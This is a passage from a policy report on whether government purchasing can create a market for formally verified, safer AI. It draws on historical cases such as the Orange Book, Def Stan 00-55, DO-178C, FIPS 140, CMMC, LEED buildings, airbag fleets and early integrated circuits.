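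The safety results were disappointing. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were regularly finding holes in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He does not separate the results by evaluation class, so this finding is mostly about ordinary products and provides little evidence about the four A1 evaluations. Ratings could also apply to conditions far from normal use. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and disabled floppy drives. In 2014 the U.S. office that had inherited the programme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of particular functions.

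The formal model of security also had problems. In an experiment with military email, a system that followed the model was almost unusable. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory argued that the model's main theorem also held for a system that responded to any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest classification, which would leave secret files unprotected. Specialists disagree about whether this refutes the model.

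The STU-III, a secure telephone from the same period, shows that suppliers would build demanding products for a government ready to buy them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had five companies compete on designs, and three went on to make products. The first reached the market less than three years after the contract award, although years of research had come before. The price of a secure phone fell from more than $10,000 to about $2,000. In 1990 the Defense Department bought several thousand, most of them to lend to its contractors, because a secure call requires a secure phone at both ends.

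### Britain's requirement for formal methods

Britain's Ministry of Defence required more than A1 did. Its Defence Standard 00-55, issued in interim form in April 1991, made suppliers of safety-critical software specify it formally and verify the code as well as the design.

The dispute began before the ministry released a draft. In April 1989 a defence minister, Tim Sainsbury, told Parliament that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory, and later that month he said that the ministry preferred international standards but had found none that was adequate (Hansard, 1989). After the draft came out in May, several defence companies tried to persuade the ministry to withdraw it, according to Jones and Thomas (2022) in *The Development and Deployment of Formal Methods in the UK*. Amey (2004), in *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, remembers industry representatives queuing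 at the launch to say that the standard could not work, without proposing anything better. Amey worked for Praxis, a formal methods company that Thomas had founded, so both had reasons to favour the standard.

The companies' main objection was that the technology was not ready. The ministry tested this by making the standard mandatory for SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are too dangerous for a helicopter to take off or land. Praxis wrote the software as a subcontractor. King, Hammond and colleagues believe SHOLIS was the first project completed to the 1991 standard (*The Value of Verification*, 1999). Three of the paper's four authors worked for Praxis.

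The whole project took 19 person-years. The engineers wrote about 150 proofs about the specification and design by hand. For the code, their tools generated about 9,000 statements to prove and dealt with three quarters of them automatically. The team also recorded which activities found faults:

| Activity | Share of faults found | Share of total effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
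| Proofs about the specification and design | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Tests of separate pieces of code | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |

The two kinds of proof took 6.5 percent of the effort on SHOLIS, or about 1.2 person-years. This is far less than the extra work on LOCK's critical software, but the comparison is biased in SHOLIS's favor because the figure leaves out the time spent writing the formal specification, and the team proved that the code met its specification only for the most critical parts.

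The table probably also makes the early proofs look better than they were, because they came before any testing, when the easy faults had not yet been found. The team counted anything that needed a change as a fault, including clerical errors, and had not analysed how serious the faults were. Some were real, though, including one where the code proofs led the engineers to a path through the program that broke one of its safety conditions. A developer could then reproduce the problem by pressing a few buttons.

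The most important faults that the specification proofs uncovered were requirements written down wrongly. The logic was consistent, but a person trying to construct the proof had to understand exactly what the specification meant, and noticed that it was not what the system should do. If an AI writes thousands of proofs, this benefit may be lost, because nobody has to think through the specification. An agency buying the verified scheduler could recover some of it by paying people to work through a sample of proofs by hand.

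The ministry did not inspect any of the proofs. A separate team reviewed some of them, but that team also belonged to Praxis. A buyer that requires a proof but doesn't check it relies on the supplier's honesty and care, much as it would without the proof.

SHOLIS seems to have worked well. Amey reports no errors in sea trials or early use. Some problems emerged late, during acceptance tests, because the formal specification did not cover them. For example, the engineers could not express in their notation the requirement that the system keep running while someone removed and replaced its circuit boards. The project was evidence against the claim that nobody could meet the standard, but it did not show that an ordinary defence contractor could, since Praxis had some of the most experienced people in the country.

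The ministry kept formal methods in the full standard of 1997, which included examples from SHOLIS. It declared the standard obsolete on April 29, 2005, and expected a revised version of its companion, 00-56, to replace it. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes the revision as goal-based, with examples of different approaches that might comply. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) reports that several attempts to write usable software guidance under the new arrangement fell short. The ministry decided to bring 00-55 back because the obsolete standard was still one of its most frequently downloaded and because it wanted more clarity when it bought safety-related software.

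The new edition came out in December 2014, and GlobalSpec's *DEF STAN 00-055* lists later ones from 2016 and 2021. But the ministry did not return to its old demand for proof. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's purchasing organization, says suppliers must show that the software meets its safety requirements, with more confidence where the risk is greater. They can do so through open standards, including the civil aviation standard DO-178. Britain therefore tried both prescribing a method, which was clear but unpopular, and stating only goals, which left buyers and suppliers unsure what would be enough.

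Other customers bought formally specified software without a general rule requiring it. Praxis delivered an information system for London's air traffic controllers in 1992. It had written a formal specification while preparing its bid, which raised more than 100 questions about what the customer wanted. The specification also let both sides tell a fault from a changed requirement, so Praxis was confident enough to promise free repair of major faults for five years. The NSA paid Praxis for a trial project called Tokeneer and found no faults in it. According to Jones and Thomas, the agency also called the team's productivity the highest it had seen, but bought nothing more.

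Buyers hesitate partly because good evidence can raise regulators' expectations. Thomas attended a meeting at which Britain's air traffic service discussed a later system. Someone objected that if the service showed its regulator formal proofs, the regulator might always want them, but the service bought the system anyway.

Requiring formal verification late in a project is expensive. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency was largely an American product with no formal specification, and the British regulator decided it needed formal verification. The work lasted from 1989 to 1993, employed more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. A later review attributed much of the cost to translating the existing documents into formal notation by hand.

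### Certified aircraft software

Aircraft software looks like the most successful case of buyers paying for assurance. It is expensive, almost every supplier of critical systems provides it, and airliners are very safe. The standard, DO-178C, comes from RTCA, a U.S. non-profit body, which published it in 2011 with its European counterpart. It sets a level for each piece of software according to the worst effect a failure could have:

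| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious injuries or a few deaths | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The tests get stricter as the level rises. At level C, they must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. A supplier may use formal proof to meet some of the objectives but does not have to.

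Civil airworthiness authorities, such as the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, require evidence that an aircraft's software is safe, whether the buyer is an airline, a cargo company or a government. DO-178C is the usual way to provide that evidence. Because the requirement covers every manufacturer, none can win sales by skipping the work and offering a cheaper flight-control system. The 25 to 40 percent that Hilderman estimates for the standard is therefore the cost of complying with a regulation, not a premium that governments chose to pay as customers. It shows that an industry can bear a sizeable premium when all competitors face the same one. An agency that asks for a certificate when no one else does is in a weaker position.

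Military purchasers have more choice, because armed forces generally approve their own aircraft. They can write the civil standard into a contract or, as the British ministry does, accept compliance with it as evidence towards meeting their own standard. Either way, they avoid inventing a requirement that suppliers have never seen. But the civil standard was not written for combat, so the British guidance also tells projects to address risks that only military users face.

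Formal techniques helped Lockheed meet the civil standard for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Lockheed wrote the mission computer's software in SPARK, a restricted programming language that Praxis sold for analysis and proof, and aimed for level A under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B. Amey reports that development cost a quarter of what Lockheed had expected, mainly because the programmers made fewer mistakes and so repeated fewer tests. The figure comes from a seller of the language and depends on how accurate Lockheed's original estimate was. Still, the explanation is plausible, because level A testing is so expensive that preventing errors can pay for itself. A buyer of ordinary software, which is tested much less, should not expect the same saving.

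Airliners have an excellent safety record, but pilot training, maintenance, duplicate equipment and accident investigation all contribute to it, and nobody has worked out how much is due to the software standard. The standard also cannot correct a bad requirement. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the designers had underestimated how dangerous this failure would be and had let the software rely on a single sensor.

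### Encryption and contractors' security today

Two U.S. requirements now in force have opposite strengths. FIPS 140 covers the module that encrypts data in a product, and a laboratory can test most of its requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is broader and covers how a whole company protects the Defense Department's information.

Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information must use a module with a FIPS 140 certificate. The supplier pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results with a Canadian partner agency. Agencies have had no legal power to waive the requirement since 2002. Suppliers have responded by obtaining thousands of certificates.

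The main drawback is delay. Suppliers have often waited more than a year for NIST's review, and in 2024 NIST began issuing shorter-lived interim certificates to reduce the backlog. Certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, which pushed suppliers to get new ones under FIPS 140-3. Each certificate covers a particular version of the module, so when a supplier fixes a security hole, an agency may have to choose between the certified version with the known flaw and the fixed version, which is not yet certified. An agency buying verified-safe AI would face the same choice if a change to the world model meant a long wait for a new certificate.

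Validation can even introduce a flaw. In 2019 Yubico, which makes small security keys for logging in, found that some of its FIPS-validated keys produced partly predictable random numbers just after starting up. The self-tests the standard requires had left predictable data in memory. The company's ordinary keys did not have the problem.

The defence department created CMMC because suppliers' own claims of compliance had proved unreliable. From 2017, suppliers that handled certain sensitive information had to follow NIST's security requirements, but the department initially accepted their word that they did. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that auditors examined nine contractors in 2019 and found that they were missing many of the controls, including some of the most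 basic. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply based on their own assessment, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements.

The department first decided to have outside assessors certify nearly all suppliers before they could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the burden, and critics argued that this would let private assessors do the government's job of deciding who could compete for public work. After receiving about 850 public comments, the department reduced the number of suppliers that would need an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

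The revised rule began to apply to new contracts on November 10, 2025. At first it mostly requires self-assessments. From November 10, 2026, it generally requires outside certification for many contracts involving sensitive information, and it takes full effect on November 10, 2028. The standard for a typical supplier of sensitive work has 110 requirements.

Schoemaker cites the draft rule's estimates that a company would spend about $14,300 a year if it assesses itself and $37,000 if it needs certification. Across roughly 80,000 companies, the difference is $1.8 billion a year. The estimated total was about $4 billion a year for suppliers and others outside the department, and $10 million for the department itself. None of these figures includes the cost of meeting the security requirements. The department will pay some of these costs indirectly through higher prices, but they won't appear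 as a line in any contract.

False statements about compliance can be expensive too. In March 2025 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act. It had reported a security score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later told the company that its score was −142, but the company did not correct the report for almost a year, by which time the government had subpoenaed it. Such cases give other suppliers a reason to be honest, but they come long after the Department of Defense has shared its data. A buyer that requires a proof can check it before accepting delivery, rather than relying on a whistleblower to report a false claim later.

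Nobody yet knows whether CMMC reduces theft of defence information. The audits measure how many requirements a company meets, but a company that meets them all can still lose data in a way the requirements do not cover.

Schoemaker draws five lessons for AI from this history. The government should sort AI systems into levels of risk, and audit suppliers only where the risk justifies the cost. It should train contracting staff before the rules take effect. The Pentagon made its security requirements mandatory in 2017 but did not formally require training for its own staff until 2020. The government should use outside auditors but make the final decision itself. It should also require suppliers to report AI incidents and let agencies share the reports.

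The first two lessons are sound, and they are reasons not to demand a certificate for every AI product. Schoemaker points out, for example, that federal guidance at the time set the same minimum practices for a sorting arm on an assembly line and a missile's targeting system. A flight scheduler would fall somewhere between the two.

The advice on auditors is harder to apply. Schoemaker expects outside audits to work better for AI than they did for CMMC, because an auditor would examine one product instead of a whole company. The precedent is FedRAMP, in which private assessors examine cloud services and the government decides whether to authorize them. But FedRAMP assessors work from a long list of settled security controls, and Cotra objects that no such list exists for the most serious AI risks.

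### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in how many buyers insisted on the evidence, how clearly they defined it and whether they accepted less:

| Requirement | Demand | Clarity | Waivers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, B2 to A1 | Few buyers | Evaluators had to interpret key terms | Common | Years of development and evaluation |
| C2 by '92 | Most shared federal systems | Same disputes, but familiar features | Some | Low enough for standard products |
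| Def Stan 00-55 (1991) | British defence only | Clear about method | Ministry later dropped the standard | Proofs took 6.5% of effort on SHOLIS |
| DO-178C | Makers of civil aircraft everywhere | Detailed objectives for each level | Buyers cannot grant them | 25–40% more, by Hilderman's estimate |
| FIPS 140 | All federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data | Narrow and testable | None allowed by law | Laboratory fees and long waits |
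| CMMC | About 80,000 defence suppliers | 110 requirements for typical sensitive work | Self-assessment was accepted for years | About $37,000 a year for certification |

Firm demand seems to matter most. Many suppliers obtained C2 ratings and FIPS 140 certificates because they expected to lose sales without them. A1 suppliers lacked that demand because the government praised high assurance but then bought other products.

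C2 and FIPS 140 were also much easier to meet than A1, so their success may owe as much to modest requirements as to buyers' insistence. DO-178C is the only case in the table that combines a demanding requirement with wide, lasting compliance, and it is backed by a regulator. The STU-III phone suggests that a purchaser can sometimes get a demanding product without a regulator, but the NSA helped pay for years of research and worked with suppliers on the design, and the Defense Department then ordered thousands of the phones.

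Clear requirements helped, but they were not enough to create a market. Praxis could offer a warranty because it had a precise specification, and FIPS 140 suppliers know fairly well what a laboratory will test. But the requirements in 00-55 were also clear, and the ministry still gave it up. Unclear requirements did more obvious damage, since Orange Book suppliers could spend years on a product without knowing which rating it would receive.

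Agencies grant waivers partly because they require more than suppliers can deliver. No C2 personal computers existed, so the Air Force had to drop the requirement or go without computers. Each waiver gave suppliers another reason not to invest. An agency that wants a verified scheduler could avoid this by starting with limits that at least two suppliers can already prove their products meet, and announcing a date for the harder ones. It would also have to budget for the more expensive tool in advance, because suppliers have seen governments announce such requirements and then buy the cheaper product.

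## Whether public demand changes what private buyers get

An agency that buys a verified scheduler makes its own flights safer. Supporters of a first market hope that airlines will then buy the tool. This would be a spillover, meaning that public purchasing changes what private buyers purchase or what suppliers offer. Spillovers have happened with some products, but they look unlikely for general AI models, mainly because governments buy only a small part of what the leading developers sell.

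### How a government purchase can reach other buyers

The simplest mechanism is spreading fixed costs. If the agency's contract pays for proving the scheduler's gate, the supplier can offer an airline the same gate for little more than the cost of adapting it.

Suppliers also gain expertise. Engineers who have built one world model of aircraft and crews will probably build the next one faster. Green purchasing shows signs of this. In *It's not easy being green*, Rohrer and colleagues (2026) compared nearly six million U.S. federal contracts and found that green ones cost 18 to 43 percent more than similar ordinary ones, but that the premium declined with experience. Green contracts also had more delays and modifications.

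A large buyer can also settle on a common standard. Without one, suppliers may not want to train staff to produce a certificate that no customer requests, and customers may not request it because hardly any supplier offers it. Finally, a public purchase can show that a product works. An airline might ignore a sales presentation about verified scheduling software but pay attention to two years of flight records from an agency that used it.

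The fixed-cost mechanism needs the most public money. A supplier will build the verified version if:

margin × (public sales + private sales) ≥ fixed cost

The margin is the share of each sale left after the cost of serving the customer. Suppose verifying a product costs $500 million, the margin is 30 percent, and governments will buy $1 billion worth. Public sales contribute $300 million, so the supplier needs another $200 million from private customers, which takes about $667 million in sales. Without any private sales, the supplier would need a 50 percent margin on government sales.

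Only extra sales count in this calculation, because a bank that switches from the ordinary version to the verified one at the same price and margin adds nothing to the supplier's profit. If private customers switch without adding sales, the supplier has to charge them more to cover the missing $200 million. A 10 percent surcharge would raise that much only if the customers paying it already spent $2 billion.

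The flight scheduler passes this test easily. The agency pays an extra $2.6 million a year, or $13 million over five years. The specialists who write and maintain the specification and world model cost $3.25 million over the same period, and even a proof at seL4's old rate would add only $3.6 million. One public contract can therefore pay for the verified version even if the supplier sells none to airlines.

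### Green buildings in California

The most relevant study of spillovers, Simcoe and Toffel's *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), is about buildings. In the 2000s, some California cities began to require environmental standards for new municipal buildings but not for private ones. The standard was usually LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design), a voluntary certificate that the non-profit U.S. Green Building Council gives to buildings that earn enough points on a list of environmental features. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities registered more buildings for LEED anyway.

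Cities with such policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel started with 2001 to 2008 data on 735 cities and matched them on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 comparison cities. After weighting, the two groups no longer differed significantly in income, education or several other measures of green preferences. The four largest cities in the state had no close match, so Simcoe and Toffel left them out.

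A second comparison covered 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one, and matched them with 291 others. The study also counted building professionals who had passed the LEED exam:

| Cities | Extra private LEED registrations a year | Extra accredited professionals a year |
|---|---|---|
| With a policy | 2.1 (30%) | 9.2 (22%) |
| Next to a city with a policy | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (10%) |

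The counts are a better guide than the percentages, because the 30 percent figure is a yearly gain divided by an average of 7.4 registrations, which seems to be a total for all eight years. NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that LEED spread "nearly twice as fast" in cities with a policy.

The effect is surprisingly large compared with the public purchases that are thought to have caused it. The policies led to about 0.56 extra government registrations per city each year, so each extra public building went with almost four extra private ones. The policies may have worked very well, or cities may have adopted them when local developers were already building greener, in ways that Prius ownership does not measure. The neighbouring cities help somewhat in separating these explanations, since they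 did not choose the policy themselves.

Comparing each city with its own past gives weaker results. Private registrations rose faster after a policy, but the change was statistically significant only in neighbouring cities, not in the cities that had adopted the policy. Professionals in the neighbouring cities had also started to seek accreditation at a higher rate before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public discussion before the vote may have prompted them, but the increase could also reflect a regional trend that would have continued without any policy.

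The study also tested explanations for the spillover. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, which suggests that the policies did not work mainly by making people aware of LEED. It was also no stronger in small markets with little competition, which suggests that price cuts by established suppliers were not the cause. The remaining explanations are that new suppliers entered the market and that developers and professionals stopped waiting for each other. In a further analysis, a larger supply of professionals led to more private registrations, and each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

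Private developers had good reasons to follow the cities' example. Other studies had found that certified buildings earned 3 to 5 percent more rent, while the extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project. Government also accounted for 26 percent of U.S. spending on maintenance and repair construction, and LEED was just becoming the dominant standard. Simcoe and Toffel warn against assuming the same result where these conditions are missing.

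As with green building, buyers and suppliers of verified AI are each waiting for the other to move first, but the buyers may not be able to charge more, as owners of green buildings can through higher rent. Passengers are unlikely to pay 3 percent more because a program has proved that the crew is rested, although an insurer might lower the airline's premium. Expertise would also spread more slowly, because learning to write a good formal specification takes much longer than preparing for the LEED exam. In 2004 that exam cost about $350, and one website advised a preparatory course and 20 more hours of study.

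The study did not measure whether the extra LEED buildings used less energy. AI certification could likewise spread without improving safety, since airlines might obtain certificates for a specification that leaves out the main hazards.

### Public demand and private research

Government purchasing may also change what companies invent. *Does the Technological Content of Government Demand Matter for Private R&D?* (Slavtchev and Wiederhold, 2016) examines federal purchases, excluding research contracts, in all 50 U.S. states and Washington, D.C., from 1999 to 2009. Each dollar of purchases that shifted from other industries to high-tech ones was associated with about 21 cents of additional research spending by companies.

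Research-heavy states may attract high-tech contracts, so the study also used changes in the number of a state's senators on the Appropriations Committee, which controls federal spending. Senators tend to bring home visible projects such as roads and public buildings, which lowers the high-tech share for reasons unrelated to local research. The result held up, which supports the idea that companies invest where the government buys. But the study covers products ranging from aircraft to computers and does not show whether the research made any of them safer.

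Paying for research directly seems to have a stronger effect. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used data from OECD countries and French companies and found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research, much of it for defence, led to 5 or 6 percent more privately funded research. For verified AI, this is an argument for funding proof tools, as ARIA does, whether or not agencies pay more for finished products.

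### When private buyers move the other way

Public demand can also make private buyers worse off. In *Buying Green*, Marron (1997) showed that green purchasing can partly offset its own benefits if each extra unit costs more to produce than the last. When the government switches to the green product, its price rises and some private customers stop buying it. The ordinary product gets cheaper because the government has stopped buying it, so private customers buy more of it. With large economies of scale, the opposite can happen, because public orders lower the green product's cost for everyone.

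Suppose only one team can build world models for schedulers, and it can serve ten customers a year. If government agencies take eight of the ten places, airlines will have to outbid each other for the other two. The seller of the ordinary tool has lost eight customers and offers discounts to replace them. Agencies get safer schedules, but some airlines that would have bought the verified tool now buy the ordinary one.

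In the long run, software should be closer to Marron's favourable case, because copying a finished gate costs almost nothing. In the short run, few people can write specifications and world models, and a sudden government mandate could use up most of their time. An agency could reduce this risk by announcing its orders well ahead and paying suppliers to train more people.

Chiappinelli, Dalò and Giuffrida (2024), in *The Greener, the Better?*, tested Marron's worry on a U.S. federal programme that favours products with recycled content and spends about $88 billion a year. They followed publicly traded companies from 2007 to 2019. After a company won its first green contract, its sales to private customers rose, so it was not simply diverting green products to the government. It also spent more on research, and its emissions fell by about 5 percent relative to its assets. But the study found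 no detectable fall in total emissions, and the winners already differed in size from other companies before the contracts, which makes their growth hard to attribute to them.

A study of Swedish cleaning contracts is less encouraging. Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015), in *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, examined 337 purchases with 28 environmental criteria. The criteria had little effect on which companies bid or how many did, although contractors' associations often predict that such requirements will drive suppliers away. Some made bids more likely to fail to qualify. Perhaps the criteria were too mild to change suppliers' plans.

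Simcoe and Toffel mention two other ways a policy could backfire. If a standard has a sharp cut-off, suppliers may do only enough to meet it. A company that could prove a breach rate of 1 in 1,000,000 might stop at the agency's cap of 1 in 100,000. A government can also lock a market into a poor standard, particularly one that companies wrote to prevent stricter regulation.

### The government's airbag cars

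In the early 1980s, American carmakers were reluctant to sell airbags. The Reagan administration revoked a rule requiring automatic crash protection in 1981, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the revocation was unlawful. In the meantime, GSA, which buys the federal government's cars, decided to order some with airbags, and only Ford bid.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, joined GSA, the federal purchasing agency, in buying 5,000 Ford Tempos from the 1985 model year with factory-fitted driver's airbags. The Defense Department bought another 300. The main purpose was to show that airbags protected people in crashes without causing serious problems in daily use. NHTSA also supported fitting 539 police cars with airbags. It later reported that airbags in these fleets had inflated 167 times in crashes, with no known failures to inflate as designed. It also reported two inflations without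 a crash, neither of which injured anyone.

The General Services Administration (GSA) ordered 5,000 cars, fewer than one in a thousand of those sold in the United States that year, so the order cannot have done much to spread fixed costs. But it gave Ford a reason to put airbags into a production car and everyone else some evidence about them. Ford began offering airbags to the public as an option, and insurers including Travelers and Allstate bought Tempos for their own staff. GSA ordered 1,500 more in 1987 for $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

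At almost the same time, in July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole signed an order requiring driver's airbags or automatic seat belts in all cars by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). Chrysler made driver's airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, when the deadline was close, so nobody can tell how much GSA's fleet influenced the decision. The purchase may have helped airbags compete with automatic belts. Every new American car has airbags because Congress later made them compulsory.

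GSA's order is still a useful model for verified AI because it was small and had a clear purpose. An agency could buy the verified scheduler for part of its fleet, publish the number of plans the gate rejected and the breaches that occurred anyway, and let airlines judge the results. A few thousand cars have enough crashes in a few years to show that an airbag works, but a tool that prevents very rare accidents could run for decades without producing that kind of evidence. The agency would have to report near misses and rejected plans instead.

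### Military orders for integrated circuits

Integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, are the best-known case of public demand creating a private market. In 1962 the U.S. government bought all of them. History of Computer Communications, an online history, reproduces the economist Richard Nelson's figures, from which private sales follow by subtraction:

| Year | Total sales | Government | Private | Government share |
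|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 0 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

Government purchases of integrated circuits grew every year, but private purchases grew much faster. Early on, NASA chose the circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. FedTech's *How government helped spur microchip industry* (2018) quotes the researcher Slomovic's view that these two decisions moved the circuits into large-scale production.

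Prices fell quickly at first. According to EEJournal, the laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid $43.50 each for its first 100 circuits in February 1962 and $29.10 each for 200 more in April. Apollo eventually used about 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Private customers would probably not have bought so many at that price, because they had less need for small, light electronics than Apollo did.

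The military also demanded reliability. *Procuring Innovation* (Price, 2015) describes how Fairchild Semiconductor agreed in 1958 to supply the first Minuteman missile with transistors hundreds of times more reliable than any available. Its devices kept failing at random, and tests showed that a tap from a pencil could knock loose specks of metal inside, causing short circuits. Fairchild responded with a new manufacturing process that sealed the surface of the chip, and the industry later used it for integrated circuits. This is probably the closest historical parallel to a first market for verified AI, because a public customer insisted on much stronger assurance and private customers ended up with better products.

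Integrated circuits are still an unusually favourable case. The government was the entire market at first and was willing to pay high prices. It also paid for research. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce of Fairchild estimated that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. Noyce was selling the circuits, so he had reason to stress the companies' share.

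Most importantly, private buyers wanted the integrated circuits that the government had paid to develop. A computer maker that switched to them got a smaller machine that broke down less often and soon cost less. A company that switches to verified AI may instead get a slower assistant whose main benefit is a lower chance of harming other people. The comparison is closer when the buyer itself would suffer from a failure, as an airline would after a crash.

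### How much of the AI market governments buy

The federal government provides a small share of the leading developers' revenue. In December 2026 Fortune put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion. The company's best-known federal contract, a 2025 agreement with the Defense Department, had a ceiling of $200 million. Even if the department had paid all of that in one year, it would equal about 0.4 percent of that revenue.

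That figure leaves out civilian agencies and sales through cloud companies and contractors that build on OpenAI's models. If the true total were five times as large, it would be $1 billion a year, or 2 percent. This is a rough guess, more likely too high than too low. Federal spending would have to grow many times over to match government's 26 percent share of repair construction, let alone its 37 percent share of integrated circuits in 1968.

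A customer that accounts for 2 percent of sales cannot expect a developer to redesign its main product. It can still specify a standard or run a demonstration, as GSA did with an airbag order that was a far smaller share of the car market. Governments also account for a much larger share of sales for some narrow tools. They may be the main customers for military transport planning software, and many public bodies buy firewalls for power grids and water systems. In these markets, an agency is a large enough customer to get the product changed.

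### Comply, sell a separate version or leave

When an agency requires verification, a supplier can verify its product for everyone, build a separate version for government, or give up the government's business. The choice depends heavily on private customers. Suppose again that verification costs $500 million and that public sales are $1 billion at a 30 percent margin. The developer also has $40 billion of private sales over the same period, but would lose 2 percent of them because the verified product is slower. A separate government version would cost only $200 million because it can do less.

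| Choice | Profit compared with leaving the federal market |
|---|---|
| Verify one product for everyone, same price | Loss of $440 million |
| Verify one product for everyone, private customers pay 2 percent more | Gain of $344 million |
| Separate government version | Gain of $100 million |
| Leave | 0 |

In the first row, the developer earns $300 million from public sales but spends $500 million on verification and loses $240 million of profit on private customers who leave. Because the private market is so large, the remaining private customers would have to pay only about 1.4 percent more for the developer to prefer one verified product to a separate version. The developer therefore has a strong reason to offer the certificate to all private buyers if they value it even slightly, but public demand at this scale is not enough if they don't.

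The figures are invented, but developers of general models would most likely respond by making a separate version for government. They already make such versions. In 2025, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Gov and Anthropic announced Claude Gov models for national security agencies. A separate version would protect the agency but leave most of the private market as it was. Private buyers could still benefit somewhat, because the developer's staff would gain experience with verification and might reuse the check elsewhere. An agency could encourage this by requiring the supplier to offer the verified version to any customer on similar terms, though it would need to show that the requirement served its own needs.

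Developers seem less likely to leave than these profits suggest. The $1 deals of 2025 imply that developers value federal users well beyond what those users pay at first, and a government contract can reassure other customers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms because they would have permitted uses it opposed, not because they required evidence. However, a small supplier that can't produce a certificate might have to leave.

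If a requirement is cheap to meet and does not inconvenience other customers, suppliers may find it simplest to upgrade the standard product, as most did with C2. This might apply to a gate that checks an agent's payments against a spending limit, but it would not apply to a quantilizer that makes the product a quarter less useful.

### Pooling demand between governments

Several governments could make the same request together. Under the supplier's condition, about $1.67 billion of public sales would cover the $500 million cost without any private sales. Chiappinelli and colleagues cite an estimate that public purchasing makes up 12 percent of the world economy. If governments bought AI in the same proportion, they would account for around $6 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion. They probably buy much less than that today, but the figure gives an idea of how much they could buy together.

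Governments would find it hard to agree on what to ask for, because countries have different rules on crew rest, and ten slightly different specifications could mean ten certificates. A supplier could partly solve this by proving that the gate enforces whatever rest period the customer sets between, say, 8 and 14 hours. Each government could then choose its own limit without a new proof. Governments would also have to accept one another's reviews of the world model, or each supplier would pay for the same review many times.

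Political differences are harder to fix. A government that prefers domestic suppliers gains little from a shared requirement if a foreign company is best placed to meet it, and military customers may not want to reveal their specifications to anyone. A shared requirement seems most feasible for civilian tools that several countries already use in similar ways, such as air traffic systems.

Large private customers could also adopt the agency's specification. Moreira Tomei and colleagues point out that the purchasing rules of companies such as Walmart and Apple already influence their suppliers' labour conditions, environmental practices and product quality. If a few airlines and their insurers did so, the supplier would have much more reason to maintain the specification than if only the agency asked for it.

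### Paying for a product that does not exist yet

A supplier may doubt that the government will buy. If the supplier thinks there is a 60 percent chance, it will count the promised $1 billion as only $600 million, and the private sales it needs will rise from $667 million to almost $1.07 billion. An *advance market commitment* removes much of this doubt because it binds the buyer to purchase or subsidize a product if someone develops it and it passes a stated test.

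The standard example is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease. In 2007 governments and philanthropists promised $1.5 billion to subsidize doses for poorer countries, and by 2011 manufacturers had qualifying vaccines and contracts to supply them (Pinsent 2024, *How to start an advance market commitment*). Pinsent reports that the commitment saved about five years and 700,000 lives. These estimates depend on what companies would have done otherwise. Companies were already well advanced in developing the vaccines when the money was promised, so the commitment probably did more to get factories built than to bring about a discovery.

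Frontier, a 2022 commitment to buy $925 million of carbon removal, is a closer parallel to verified AI because carbon removal was an immature technology. Only about $30 million had been spent on it before then. Pinsent expects it will take billions more before the price is low enough for a mass market.

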